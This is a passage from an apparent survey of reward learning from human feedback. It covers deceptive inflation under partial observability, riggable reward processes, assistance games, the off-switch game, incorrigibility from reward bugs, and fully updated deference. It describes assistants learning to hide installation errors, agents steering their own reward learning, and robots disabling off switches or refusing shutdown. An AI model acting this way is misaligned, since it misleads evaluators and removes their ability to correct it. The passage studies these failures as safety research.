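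V(o) = Σ B(s | o) · G(s)

where the sum runs over every possible s. She then chooses between records as a Boltzmann-rational evaluator would, with V as the reward.

Ordinary RLHF assumes that she compared the true returns instead. Suppose that β is 1 and that what happened fully determines the record, written O(s). With unlimited comparisons, training then learns, up to a constant,

G_obs(s) = V(O(s))

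This is the apparent return of s. Two sequences of events that leave the same record get the same score, however different they were. J is a policy's average true return, and J_obs is its average apparent return. Ordinary RLHF maximizes J_obs.

The evaluator in this model judges sensibly from what she saw. If she also knew exactly which policy produced the record and reasoned perfectly, J_obs would equal J, because her overestimates and underestimates would cancel out on average. But she keeps interpreting a silent log the same way while training changes the behavior that produces such logs.

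### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

A course of events can look better or worse than it was. Lang and colleagues call G_obs(s) − G(s) the overestimation error when it is positive, and G(s) − G_obs(s) the underestimation error when that is positive. Let E⁺ and E⁻ be the averages of these two errors under a policy. They define two kinds of bad behaviour relative to a reference policy:

- Deceptive inflation: E⁺ is higher than under the reference policy, and so is J_obs.
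- Overjustification: E⁻ is lower than under the reference policy, and so is J.

In overjustification, the evaluator becomes better informed but the work gets worse. Lang and colleagues compare it to a PhD student who has one hour a week with an adviser and spends all of it on the details of last week's work, leaving no time to plan the next steps. Deceptive inflation does not require an intention to deceive, because it is defined only in terms of the evaluator's errors and the apparent return.

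Their main theorem assumes that what happened fully determines the record. If a policy π* is truly optimal but doesn't maximise J_obs, and a policy π_obs maximises J_obs but isn't truly optimal, then π_obs must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both relative to π*.

The proof takes only a few lines. For any policy,

J_obs − J = E⁺ − E⁻

Moving from π* to π_obs raises J_obs and lowers J, so J_obs − J grows. Because this difference equals E⁺ − E⁻, it can grow only if E⁺ rises or E⁻ falls. A rise in E⁺ together with the higher J_obs is deceptive inflation, and a fall in E⁻ together with the lower J is overjustification.

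The theorem doesn't show how much true return the policy loses. It also doesn't require a separate reward model. Lang and colleagues point out that it covers direct preference optimisation, a popular method that trains the policy directly on the comparisons.

### A failed installation

In their first example, an assistant has to install graphics drivers and then CUDA, a package for running computations on graphics chips. The evaluator reads the log. Installing the drivers is worth 1, and a working copy of CUDA adds 10. A failed attempt at CUDA subtracts 5, or 6 if the assistant hid the error messages. Once the drivers are in place, the assistant can stop, try CUDA with errors shown, or try it with errors hidden. A failed attempt with errors hidden leaves the same log as stopping, with no mention of CUDA.

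Suppose CUDA installs successfully half the time. Stopping is worth 1, trying with errors shown is worth 3.5 on average (half of 11 plus half of −4), and trying with errors hidden is worth 3. The best policy is therefore to try the installation and show any errors.

Now suppose that when the log doesn't mention CUDA, the evaluator thinks it equally likely that the assistant stopped and that it hid a failure. She then values such a log at −2, halfway between 1 and −5, and values an open failure at −4, its true value. Trying with errors hidden therefore has an apparent value of 4.5, against 3.5 for showing them, so RLHF trains the assistant to hide its errors, a behavior called deceptive inflation.

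A more suspicious evaluator would prevent it. If she puts the probability of a hidden failure above 5/6, she judges silence to be worse than an open failure, and the assistant learns to show its errors. In simulations, the learned policy switched at exactly this threshold.

Suspicion can also do harm. Suppose CUDA has only a 10% chance of installing, so the assistant should stop after the drivers, but the evaluator is 90% sure that silence means a hidden failure. Stopping then appears to her to be worth −4.4, while trying CUDA and showing the likely failure has a true and apparent value of −2.5. The assistant therefore learns to attempt an installation that will probably fail, to prove that it hid nothing, which is called overjustification. Lang and colleagues show that when the chance of success is above zero but below one third, ordinary RLHF doesn't teach the assistant to stop at any level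 of suspicion.

These failures occur because the reward model does not account for what the evaluator could see, which is one of the four possible sources of difference between learned and explicit models. They do not depend on neural networks, since the simulated reward was a list with one number for each state, fitted by logistic regression to the evaluator's exact choice probabilities.

### What a correct belief model recovers

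If the modeller knows B, the fix is straightforward in principle. In the loss, the modeller averages the candidate reward over what the evaluator might have believed about each record, instead of assuming that she compared two courses of events. The rest of the training stays the same, so a learned reward can have an explicit observation model built into its loss.

Lang and colleagues prove exactly what this version can recover. A return G̃ fits unlimited comparisons if and only if

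G̃ = G + G′ + c

where c is a constant and G′ meets two conditions. Its average must be zero under the evaluator's belief for every possible record, and it must be realisable, meaning that some assignment of rewards to individual states produces it. In the language of linear algebra, B is a matrix with a row for each record and a column for each course of events. The first condition places G′ in the kernel of B, the set of returns that B turns into zero. The ambiguity is the overlap between this kernel and the realisable returns.

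In the CUDA example, a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed error messages. If the evaluator thinks the two cases are equally likely, we can add 100 to the return for success with suppression and subtract 100 from the return for ordinary success. The evaluator's choice probabilities stay the same, but the best policy under the new reward is to suppress errors. We therefore can't rule out this reward from the evaluator's choices, even with a perfect model of the evaluator's beliefs.

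In a second example, the evaluator's feedback leaves no ambiguity about the values of the outcomes. The assistant installs Python and then possibly NumPy, a library for numerical work. By default, the installer reports only errors, so successfully installing NumPy leaves the same log as stopping after Python. The assistant can turn on a longer log that proves success, but the evaluator dislikes reading it. The value of stopping after Python follows from three outcomes she can recognise: a failed NumPy installation with Python in place, the same failure without Python, and doing nothing. Subtracting the second value from the first and adding the third gives the value of stopping after Python. Her average for the log that both outcomes share then determines the value of installing NumPy silently.

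The researchers tested both versions of RLHF on four cases with a simulated evaluator. The figures in brackets are each policy's loss in average return compared with the best policy.

| Chance of success, and what the evaluator thinks silence means | Best policy | Ordinary RLHF | Belief-aware RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA 50%; hidden failure 50% likely | Try, show errors | Try, hide errors (0.5) | Try, hide errors (0.5) |
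| CUDA 10%; hidden failure 90% likely | Stop after drivers | Try, show errors (3.5) | Stop after drivers (0) |
| NumPy 50%; silent success 90% likely | Try, default log | Stop after Python (2) | Try, default log (0) |
| NumPy 50%; silent success 10% likely | Try, default log | Try, long log (0.5) | Try, default log (0) |

Ordinary RLHF failed in all four cases, and the belief-aware version failed in one. Lang and colleagues attribute one of the belief-aware version's three successes, the CUDA case with a 10% chance, to luck, because the ambiguity remained and training happened to learn a harmless reward. The two NumPy results are better evidence for the method, though the simulated evaluator followed the assumed model exactly and the learner was given the evaluator's beliefs.

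Nobody will know a real evaluator's beliefs exactly, so B will contain some error. If the ambiguity is zero and the error in B is small, the error in the inferred return has a bound proportional to the error in B. This bound grows as the evaluator's beliefs come closer to creating an ambiguity, so it can be too loose to be useful even when the ambiguity is zero. If the ambiguity isn't zero, the theorem gives no such bound. Lang and colleagues construct a case in which some rewards that fit a correct belief model lead to worse policies than ordinary RLHF does.

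They also doubt that anyone could write down B for a complex task, since people don't hold beliefs about every detail of a computer's state. They suggest modelling what people expect about the few features that matter to them, or letting evaluators ask the system what it did, though this works only if its answers are reliable.

### Learning processes that an agent can steer

In the installation examples, the mistake is already in the reward before the policy trains on it. A system that keeps learning its reward while it acts can also influence what it will learn. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) study an agent that tries to maximise whichever reward it ends up with in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*.

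In one example, a child asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as the goal. The child gets a reward of 10 for becoming a banker and 1 for becoming a doctor. If the child knows that the mother would say banker and the father doctor, choosing whom to ask amounts to choosing the goal. The child asks the mother, and would do so even if asking her reduced the reward by 1 under either goal, since 9 is still more than 1.

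Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process riggable if the agent's actions can change the average of the rewards it might learn, weighted by their probability. They prove that a process is riggable exactly when its possible rewards can be relabelled so that the policy the agent rates best chooses an option that is certain to be worse than another under every one of those rewards.

An agent can manipulate some unriggable processes too. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is rewarded if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the rewards for a white win and a black win, so that it is rewarded for losing. Each reward still has a 50% chance, so their average doesn't change, but the agent swaps them because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

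A stronger condition rules this out. A process is uninfluenceable if the correct reward depends only on facts about the world that the agent's actions can't change, and learning is ordinary Bayesian inference about those facts. For example, if the child knows that both parents will give the same answer, asking either of them reveals that answer.

The researchers trained agents in a small grid where money earned 10 points under the banker goal, a stethoscope earned 1 point under the doctor goal, and each step lost 0.1 points. They treated the mother's answer as the correct goal. When both parents would say doctor, the agent avoided asking either, stayed undecided between the goals, and took the money. It expected a reward of 4.9, but the expected reward under the correct goal was −0.1. When each parent's answer was an independent coin flip, the process was unriggable but influenceable, and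 the agent asked the father because he was closer. It expected 5.2 points but averaged 2.45 under the correct goal, while an agent that asked the mother would have averaged 5.0.

Armstrong and colleagues' remedy is to define the correct reward by what people would have said if the agent had followed a fixed default policy. For example, suppose an agent is told to maximise the goal that someone would have written down if the agent had never been switched on. The agent gains nothing by writing down a goal itself. But the designers have to specify the default and the meaning of "what people would have said" in advance. Armstrong and colleagues add that any process people can modify while the system runs is almost certainly riggable, which is awkward because people want to be able to correct a running system.

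The usual language-model pipeline freezes the reward model before policy training, so the policy cannot steer it within that round. Freezing does not address the problem Lang and colleagues describe, because the frozen model already rewards work that only looks good.

### Assistance games

In an assistance game, the reward is fixed and the assistant has to discover it. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines it as a game between a person and a robot who share one reward. The reward depends on the state of the world, both players' actions and a parameter θ. The person knows θ from the start and the robot doesn't, but both know its prior distribution. At every step, both act and observe each other's action. The robot is supposed to maximise the shared reward, and the person's approval matters only as evidence about θ.

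Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that an optimal pair of strategies exists in which the robot's behaviour depends only on the current state and its belief about θ. Because the robot does not need to remember the history beyond this, the game is much easier to solve than a general game in which both players have private information, although large games remain hard.

The shared reward also gives the person a reason to teach. In one example, she makes two office supplies while the robot watches, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple 1 − θ. If θ is 0.49, her best immediate choice is two staples, worth 1.02. But if the robot began with no idea about θ and concludes only that she prefers staples, it would make 90 staples, worth 45.9 to her. If she instead makes one of each, she gives up 0.02, but a robot that understands the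 signal makes 50 of each, worth 50 to her. A model that assumes people simply act on their preferences would lead the robot to misinterpret this kind of teaching.

Rohin Shah has explained how assistance games avoid rigging by contrasting them with a two-part design. In that design, an estimator infers the reward by a fixed rule, and an actor that understands the world well maximises the estimator's output. Suppose the rule treats asking for something as evidence of liking it. The actor can then give someone heroin, wait for her to ask for more, and collect an easy reward for supplying it. In an assistance game, the same system infers the reward and chooses the actions, and the true reward doesn't change during play. So a system that reasons correctly within the game can't expect its own actions to push its beliefs about the reward in a chosen direction.

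Shah acknowledges that such a system can still be wrong. If its model of people is bad enough, it may give someone heroin as an honest experiment, conclude from her reaction that she loves it, and keep supplying it. A learned reward model and the policy trained against it correspond to the two parts of Shah's first design.

### Why an uncertain robot would leave its off switch alone

The best-known result about assistance games concerns shutdown. In *The Off-Switch Game* by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), a robot has a plan but doesn't know the plan's value U to the person. It can disable its off switch and carry out the plan at once, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the plan and wait. If it waits, the person either lets it proceed or switches it off.

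Suppose the plan's value, U, is equally likely to be 10 or −6. Acting at once is worth 2 on average. If the person knows U and never makes a mistake, waiting is worth 5 on average, because she allows the good plan and stops the bad one. The robot therefore has an incentive of 3 to wait. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a perfectly rational person this incentive is never negative, and that it is positive whenever the robot thinks the plan could be either good or bad.

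The robot's incentive to wait for the person shrinks as it becomes more confident. If it is 99% sure that the plan is worth 10, acting is worth 9.84 and waiting 9.90. If the person makes the wrong choice 10% of the time, waiting is worth only about 8.90, so the confident robot does better by disabling the switch. With even odds on the plan, waiting for the same fallible person is worth 4.2, compared with 2 for acting at once. The researchers give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car already has enough information to act correctly, and the toddler's use of an off switch would add very little.

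For a Boltzmann-rational person, they derive a general formula. If the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the incentive to wait is

σ² · β · average of P(allow) · P(stop) − |μ| · P(overrule)

where P(overrule) is the chance that she goes against the robot's best guess. (The paper uses β for the reciprocal of the rationality coefficient.) The first term is the benefit of her knowledge and the second is the cost of being overruled at random. The benefit disappears if σ² is zero or if her choices have nothing to do with U.

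A robot with a point estimate has a σ² of zero, so it is willing to wait only for someone who never errs. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, prove a related result in a game where the robot learns from the person's stated preferences. If she is only boundedly rational, the robot must explicitly represent its uncertainty about her utility to remain under her supervision. They conclude that single predictions from standard neural networks aren't enough for this.

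A policy trained with a single-number reward can still accept shutdown for other reasons. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes Christiano's argument that rewarding deference and penalising attempts to avoid shutdown could make deference a stable habit. The off-switch theorem neither supports nor rules out this possibility, because it deals with what an ideal reasoner would do.

Exaggerating a robot's uncertainty to make it safer also makes it less useful. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty made it propose worse plans, and the loss grew with the number of plans it could choose from.

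### Errors that uncertainty does not cover

These theorems assume that the robot's beliefs are correct given the evidence. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) constructs games in which a programming error breaks this assumption. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the original name for assistance games.) A parameter θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1. A safe option is always worth 1, and a risky one is worth 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1. The person knows θ and recommends an option.

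There is a 10% chance that the AI system has the wrong sign in its reward function, in which case it values the risky option at 2 + 52θ, which is either 2 or 54. The system then chooses the risky option over the safe one for both values of θ, whatever the person recommends. She loses 50 in the 5% of games where the sign is wrong and θ is 1. Even if every other game goes as well as possible, her average result is −1.05.

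Adding an off switch doesn't help, because switching off is worth 0 and the faulty system assigns probability 1 to carrying on being worth at least 2. The system is uncertain about θ, as recommended in the theory, but not about the sign, which is where the error is.

Carey also examines several repairs. If the programmers hard-code the system to obey the switch, the person can secure an average of 0.9. But a faulty system will avoid the situation in which the switch works if it can. Giving the system a large reward for shutting down makes even a working system shut down. Compensating it for exactly what it would lose makes the outcome depend on trivial details, such as whether avoiding the switch is slightly worse or slightly better for the system than leaving it alone.

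Testing the model against the person's behaviour can also miss an error. Suppose a system first follows her instructions, and then acts on its own only if it could predict them. If it mistakenly records a good action and a bad action as the same action, its predictions will look perfect, but it may choose the bad action every time when it acts on its own.

Carey chose the payoffs to make the failures clear, so his examples don't show how often such errors would happen. But they show that a shutdown mechanism should still work when the errors it exists to handle occur. He recommends a small, separately verified module that can override the rest of the system, and the rest of the system should have no incentive to remove that module.

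Later proposals also separate shutdown from ordinary goals. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no single reward can guarantee full cooperation with correction in every environment where an agent can also tamper with its reward, and suggests using several rewards in strict order of priority. Benavoli and colleagues likewise give shutdown instructions absolute priority over the task. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) objects that the off-switch result assumes an agent that already tries to maximise the person's utility, when building such an agent is itself an unsolved problem. It offers a method meant to work with any goal.

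### Fully updated deference

In the off-switch game, the robot waits for the person's decision because she knows something it doesn't. The objection known as fully updated deference is that this reason disappears once the robot has learned everything it can from her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also note that if the robot has other sources of information, it might disable the switch, learn what it needs from them, and then decide for itself.

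Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains the dispute for general readers. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute raised the objection against the research programme of Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley, where much of the work on assistance games began. In the post's example, an AI system plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour and is uncertain only about the colour. It might pay close attention to people until it worked out the colour. After that, their protests about the paperclips would change nothing, because the system never considered that they might not want any.

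If the set of possible rewards contains the true one and the model of the person is right, the robot learns what the person wants, and its loss of deference does little harm. If either condition fails, the robot can become confident in the wrong reward, as in the earlier length example. Critics therefore argue that uncertainty doesn't remove the original difficulty, because the designer still has to specify a learning rule that ends at the right goal, and human correction was supposed to be the safeguard if the designer failed.

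Shah accepts that a well-specified assistant might sometimes refuse to be switched off, and he doesn't think this counts against it. If a toddler in a fit of anger wished her parents dead, parents who cared about her wouldn't comply. He also isn't worried that the assistant would eventually settle on a fixed reward, since it would have good reason to learn carefully first. An assistant with billions of years ahead of it could justify spending a thousand years to learn a single bit of information about the reward if there were more than a one-in-a-million chance that this would double the value of the outcome.

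This reply depends on the assistant having the right observation model and set of rewards, and Shah says that nobody knows how to specify them. He worries that the safety margins may be very narrow, so that a slightly wrong observation model leads to a slightly wrong reward and then to catastrophe. He isn't sure of this, because it seems hard to make an error that leads a system to approve of murder when there is so much evidence that people don't want to be murdered. Boltzmann rationality would be a poor model of someone's every muscle movement, but a realistic system could also learn from what people say. If narrow margins were the only problem, he would still want a large part of the field to work on assistance games.

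He doesn't work on assistance games himself, mainly because of how researchers build capable AI. Assistance games need explicit probability distributions over very large sets of rewards, and there are no good techniques for working with these. Deep learning instead searches for a program that performs well on its training data. To gain the benefits of an assistance game, the learned program would itself have to remain uncertain about what people want and update on their behaviour. Training checks only what the program does on the training inputs, and many programs could behave identically on those inputs without reasoning this way.

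## Simulations that compare structured and black-box models of a person

An explicit model of a person should help when its assumptions are roughly right and mislead when they are wrong. Both effects are hard to measure with real people, because nobody knows their true goals. In a simulation, researchers program the simulated person, so they know her reward and biases and can control how wrong the assistant's model of her is.

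### Merging in front of another car

In *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI* (human-robot interaction), Swamy, Schulz and colleagues (2019) directly compared the two kinds of model in a simulated driving task. A robot car starts in the middle of three lanes, with two trucks ahead blocking the middle and right lanes. A simulated human driver is behind it, in the middle or left lane. The robot does best if it moves into the left lane in front of her and she slows down to make room. If it lets her pass first, it loses progress.

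Both methods predict how the human driver will respond to each plan the robot might follow, and a planner then chooses the robot's best plan. The structured model assumes that she maximises a weighted sum of five features, and it learns only the weights. The features are keeping away from other cars, keeping to her lane, moving forward, avoiding harsh manoeuvres and staying on the road. The black-box model is a neural network with three layers of 128 units, which predicts her actions from the cars' recent movements and the robot's plan. Both methods began with data of her driving alone.

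The first test favored the structured model, because the simulated driver used exactly the features and planning method it assumed. The structured model did better than the network even before it had any data on how she reacts to another car. After fitting her solo driving, it still put some weight on avoiding collisions, so it predicted that she would make room if the robot moved in front of her. The network had no data on her reactions to other cars, so its predictions barely changed with the robot's plan, and the robot waited for her to pass.

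Swamy and colleagues then gave both methods off-policy data, meaning data collected while the robot followed a different plan, here driving near the person at constant speed. Only the structured model improved. The robot had only a mild influence on the person in those drives, but the merge depends on a strong influence, and the network couldn't extrapolate from mild to strong.

On-policy data, which the robot collects while acting on its own current model, didn't help the network either. The network predicted that she wouldn't yield, so the robot always let her pass and never collected an example of her yielding. The network improved only when the researchers mixed in drives by a robot that already had an accurate model of her responses, and even then it needed roughly ten times as much data as the structured model. Swamy and colleagues write in one place that the network trained on this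 mix caught up with the structured model, and in another that on average it still let her pass before merging.

Both models predict what a driver will do, whereas an RLHF reward model scores what an AI system did, and here the researchers gave the robot its own reward. A network fitted to human comparisons may, like the network here, extrapolate badly to behaviour unlike its data. The experiment can't show what a posterior would add, because both methods used a single best fit. The structured model did better because of its short list of features, which included the one that mattered most for the merge. Swamy and colleagues acknowledge that it could have got stuck in the same way as the network if it had learned nothing about the driver's reactions from its early data.

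### Drivers who break the assumptions

The researchers next changed the simulated driver so that the structured model's assumptions about her were wrong. One version had blind spots and another planned only one step ahead. Others disliked having cars in their blind spot, panicked and stopped when a car came close, or tried to stay in front of the robot. The structured model still did better at first. With enough data, the network matched it on most of these drivers but didn't surpass it, even though the network now had data from well-chosen drives.

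This was partly luck. The planner planned only a few steps ahead, and merging in front of an aggressive driver isn't worthwhile over such a short horizon. The structured model wrongly predicted that the driver would slow down, so the robot merged anyway and earned more reward over the whole drive. The two errors cancelled out here, but Swamy and colleagues warn that they could make each other worse in another environment. They expect a network with enough of the right data to perform better in general.

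They also tested transfer by training both models on the original driver, then having the robot meet the altered drivers without retraining. The structured model did better with the drivers who were short-sighted, slow to manoeuvre, panicky or aggressive, or who had an obstructed view. Some of these drivers were slower than the original, which made merging in front of them easier. The network's predictions got worse because the situations no longer resembled its training data. With two other drivers, who behaved much like the original, both models did about as well as before.

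The task matters too. In an earlier version of the experiment, the robot came up behind the driver to make her move out of its way. Most wrong predictions still had her leaving the lane, so they led to the right plan, and a better model of her would have helped little.

### Recorded human play

Real people can violate a structured model's assumptions more thoroughly than the altered drivers did. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, tried to predict the moves of people playing Overcooked, a game in which two players cook and deliver soup. The game's goal is known, so they only had to predict how people pursue it. In all three kitchens they tested, the Boltzmann-rational model predicted human moves no better than random guessing.

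They trace the problem to habits. Suppose someone walks to work by route A four days running, although route B is shorter. The usual model treats each day's choice as a fresh draw, so it still predicts route B on the fifth day. Laidlaw and Dragan instead apply the Boltzmann formula to whole policies, giving each policy π a probability proportional to

exp(β · J(π))

where J(π) is its average total reward. Bayes' rule then shifts probability towards policies that take route A. In Overcooked, this model adapted to each player within a game of under three minutes. It predicted moves nearly as well as a network trained on many other people's games in the same kitchens.

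The right structure can therefore also greatly reduce the data needed to model real behaviour. Laidlaw and Dragan add that the reward has to be known or come from a small class. If the reward is flexible enough to fit anything, the method becomes equivalent to imitating people directly and no longer reduces the data needed.

### Known biases help, unknown ones hurt

A model that predicts people badly can also infer the wrong reward from what they do. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) measured this effect in *Human irrationality* by simulating people with one bias each, such as short-sightedness, optimism or an exaggerated sense of control. In the simplest tests, the researchers computed the exact posterior over 64 candidate rewards from each simulated person's behaviour.

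When the robot knew the bias, biased people were often easier to learn from than perfectly rational ones. With enough data, this was true of every type of bias except one based on loss aversion, if the bias had the right strength. In one example, a large reward worth 4 lies beyond a hole, and a nearby reward is worth either 1 or 0. A rational person walks around the hole to the large reward either way, so the robot can't learn the value of the small reward from her path. A short-sighted person goes to the small reward only if it is worth 1, so the robot can learn its value from her path.

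In a driving task with four candidate rewards, the robot learned almost nothing from a driver who planned seven steps ahead, because she drove much the same way under all four. Its posterior was about as good as assigning each candidate a probability of 25%. With a driver who planned only three steps ahead, its posterior was as good as assigning the true reward a probability of 50%.

The same behaviour misleads a robot that assumes Boltzmann rationality. When a short-sighted person walks to the nearer of two rewards because she can't see the other, the robot infers that the nearer one is worth almost as much as the farther one, or more. Chan and colleagues found that this mistaken assumption harmed reward inference far more than the biases themselves did. For some people, the true reward was less probable under the posterior than under the prior, so the robot would have done better to ignore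 their behaviour.

But the model didn't have to be perfect. In many cases, a robot that knew the type of bias but not its strength still did much better than one that assumed Boltzmann rationality. This held even when the robot used the wrong formula for short-sightedness. Hong and colleagues, also using simulated people, found that a better model of the person usually led to a better learned reward.

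### Why overestimating β is worse than underestimating it

Most modellers keep the Boltzmann formula and choose a value for β. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) found in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* that overestimating β does much more harm than underestimating it.

For example, suppose two rewards are equally likely. The true one makes option A better than B by 1, and the other makes B better by 1. If the person picks B by mistake, the probability of the true reward falls from 50% to 45% for a robot that assumes a β of 0.2, to 27% if the assumed β is 1, and to 0.7% if it is 5. A person who never makes mistakes picks A, which makes the true reward more likely than the other at any of these values. A low β therefore makes the robot learn somewhat more slowly, but a high β can make it nearly rule out the true reward after a single mistake.

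Ghosal and colleagues estimate β by asking people to pursue a reward the researchers chose. If one option is better by 1 and a person picks it 62% of the time, their β is about 0.5. In simulations with noisy people, a robot that estimated β this way did about as well as one that knew the true value, and better than one that assumed a β of 1. Estimating β also helped with people who were short-sighted or who cared mostly about the most intense moment of an experience. Estimating β didn't help with optimists; no value reproduced strongly optimistic behaviour well, and the best value changed with the reward the optimists were pursuing.

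They then tried it with seven people, who gave both demonstrations and comparisons in a small grid world. The controls for demonstrations were slippery, so people often moved in directions they hadn't intended. Estimating β improved the rewards inferred from demonstrations but made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The gain was especially large when the robot could choose which type of feedback to ask for, because a robot that overestimates the quality of demonstrations asks for too many of them. The test was small, with seven people and one task, but it used mistakes made by real people rather than simulated ones.

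A reward network with β fixed at 1 can compensate for a different true β by rescaling its scores, but not when β varies between people or types of feedback, because it has only one scale for all of them.

### People who are still learning what they want

All of these models assume that the person knows her reward. In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* by Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019), she has to discover it. The setting resembles a row of four slot machines, each with an unknown chance of paying out. In each of 50 rounds, she names a machine, and the robot pulls that one or another. She then sees whether the machine it pulled paid out, but the robot sees only her choices.

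The researchers trained robots to help several simulated learners. Some robots had the right model of how the learner chose. Others assumed that she already knew which machine was best and occasionally picked another at random. The table gives the change in her total winnings compared with when she played alone.

| How the person chooses | Right model | Model that ignores learning |
|---|---|---|
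| Usually the machine with the best record so far | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Stays after a win, switches after a loss | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Each machine as often as she thinks it is the best | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Machines that could plausibly be the best, with some noise | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| A nearly optimal strategy | −0.71 | −1.50 |

Ignoring that she was still learning made the robot worse than no help in four cases out of five. (The nearly optimal player lost a little even with the right model, which the researchers attribute to imperfect training of the robot.)

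Early choices depend heavily on luck. If the best machine fails to pay on her first try, she may avoid it, and a robot that takes this as a lasting dislike will avoid it too. Chan and colleagues prove that if she always names the machine with the best record and the robot always pulls the one she has named most often, the pair can get stuck on a worse machine forever. In a variant where the robot could act before she did, a robot with the right model learned to try the machines for her, watch what she chose, and then settle on one.

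A learner who plays badly alone can be the easiest to help. Someone who stays after a win and switches after a loss never settles on the best machine, but each of her choices reveals whether the last pull paid. With help from a robot that modeled this strategy, she did almost as well as the best unassisted player. But the robot needs the right model of how the player learns. The player in the first row of the table did worse with help based on any of the other models.

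### Learning the biases from data

Wrong assumptions about a person's biases can cause large errors, so one alternative is to have a neural network learn the biases. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) tests this in simulated grid worlds. The network first learns how the person plans, including her biases. The method then searches for the reward that would make this learned planner produce her behaviour.

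Armstrong and Mindermann's impossibility result applies here, so the researchers had to add an assumption. In one version, the network first learned from 7,000 tasks with known rewards. In the other, it was given no rewards but started as an imitation of an optimal planner and was then free to change. The researchers scored each inferred reward by how much true reward a robot could earn using it, as a fraction of the maximum possible.

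Across 12 kinds of simulated person, the first version averaged 89.5% and the second 86.4%. The same network scored 79.7% when it had learned to plan like a Boltzmann-rational person and 67.0% when it had learned to plan like an optimal one. Learning the biases worked better than assuming either standard model.

But using a neural planner lowered performance. For people who planned optimally, an exact planning algorithm scored 98.1%, compared with 86.9% for the neural version that had known rewards. Shah and colleagues conclude that this loss is much larger than the benefit of learning biases, although the two look similar on these figures, with about 11 points lost and 7 to 10 gained over the Boltzmann assumption. The exact planner's score dropped to 8.7% when people made Boltzmann-style errors that it didn't account for.

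A network that learned the planner and the rewards together, without starting near optimal, was the best at predicting what people would do in new grids. Its accuracy was 72% for optimal people, compared with 64% for the version that started near optimal. Yet its inferred rewards earned only 2.6% of what was possible. The planner and rewards it learned predicted behaviour well together, but neither was useful on its own. A developer who checked only how well each model predicted people would have chosen this one, even though it had learned almost nothing about what they wanted.

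### Feedback that no candidate reward explains

An explicit model can also detect that it doesn't understand a piece of feedback. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, do this by inferring β together with the reward:

P(r, β | response) ∝ P(response | r, β) · P(r, β)

When no candidate reward explains what the person did, the estimate of β is low. At a β of 0, every reward predicts the same random choices, so the feedback gives no evidence for one reward over another. The robot's beliefs therefore change little when β is low.

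Suppose a robot arm is carrying a cup, and the robot assigns equal probability to three possible rewards: keep the cup low, keep it away from a laptop, or take a short path. The person can push the arm in six ways. Three of the pushes each achieve a different one of these goals and are worth 1 under the matching reward. A fourth turns the cup upright, which none of the three rewards includes, but it also lowers the cup a little, so it is worth 0.4 under the first reward. All other values are 0. The robot also assigns equal probability to β = 0 and β = 5.

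| What the person does | "Keep it low" if β is fixed at 5 | "Keep it low" if β is inferred | Probability that β is 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 33% | 33% | 50% |
| Pushes the cup down | 99% | 76% | 65% |
| Turns the cup upright | 78% | 38% | 11% |

With β fixed, the robot becomes fairly sure that the person wants the cup low when she only wanted to keep it upright. The low-cup reward explains her push poorly, since lowering the cup would have served it much better, but the other two rewards explain the push even less well, and the robot has to choose among the three. With β inferred, the robot mostly ignores the push. It is also cautious about clear pushes, so one push down raises the probability that she wants the cup low only to 76%. A second raises it to 94%.

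Bobu and colleagues needed a faster method for a real arm, which has to respond while someone is pushing it. Their estimate of β compares her push, u, with the gentlest push, u*, that would have had the same effect on the features the robot knows about:

β ≈ k / (2λ · (‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

k is the number of directions in which the person can push, and λ is her assumed dislike of effort. If she pushes much harder than changing those features requires, she was probably trying to change something else. The robot then changes its reward only to the extent that its model can explain the correction.

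Twelve people tried this on a robot arm. When they corrected something the robot had no feature for, the version that inferred β ended up significantly closer to the target behaviour than a version with β fixed. The two versions did equally well when the robot had a feature for what they corrected.

The method can still fail if an unknown goal resembles a known one. In another test, people guided the arm to keep a cup of coffee away from their own bodies, a goal the robot had no feature for. Some of their paths also kept the cup away from the laptop, and the robot inferred from those paths, with high confidence, that people wanted to protect the laptop. Bobu and colleagues expect this problem to grow with the number of rewards a robot can consider, because more of them will explain any single correction. The robot would then need many varied corrections before it could tell that no reward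 explained them all.

An ordinary reward network has no matching signal unless a developer adds one. Its standard loss gives the most weight to the choices to which the network assigned the lowest probability. Each comparison pushes on the score gap with a strength of 1 − P, where P is the probability the network assigned to the person's choice. A choice assigned a probability of 99% therefore has a strength of 0.01, and one assigned 1% has a strength of 0.99. This helps when the network is wrong and the person is right, but the loss doesn't distinguish that case from a slip or a misunderstanding by the person.

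Christiano and colleagues made one such addition in 2017 when they assumed a 10% chance that an answer was random. With it, the surprising choice has a strength of only about 0.15, and the model can calculate an 85% probability that the answer was random. That probability falls if the network later fits the odd answers, as a large network often can.

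## Experiments on spurious features in learned rewards

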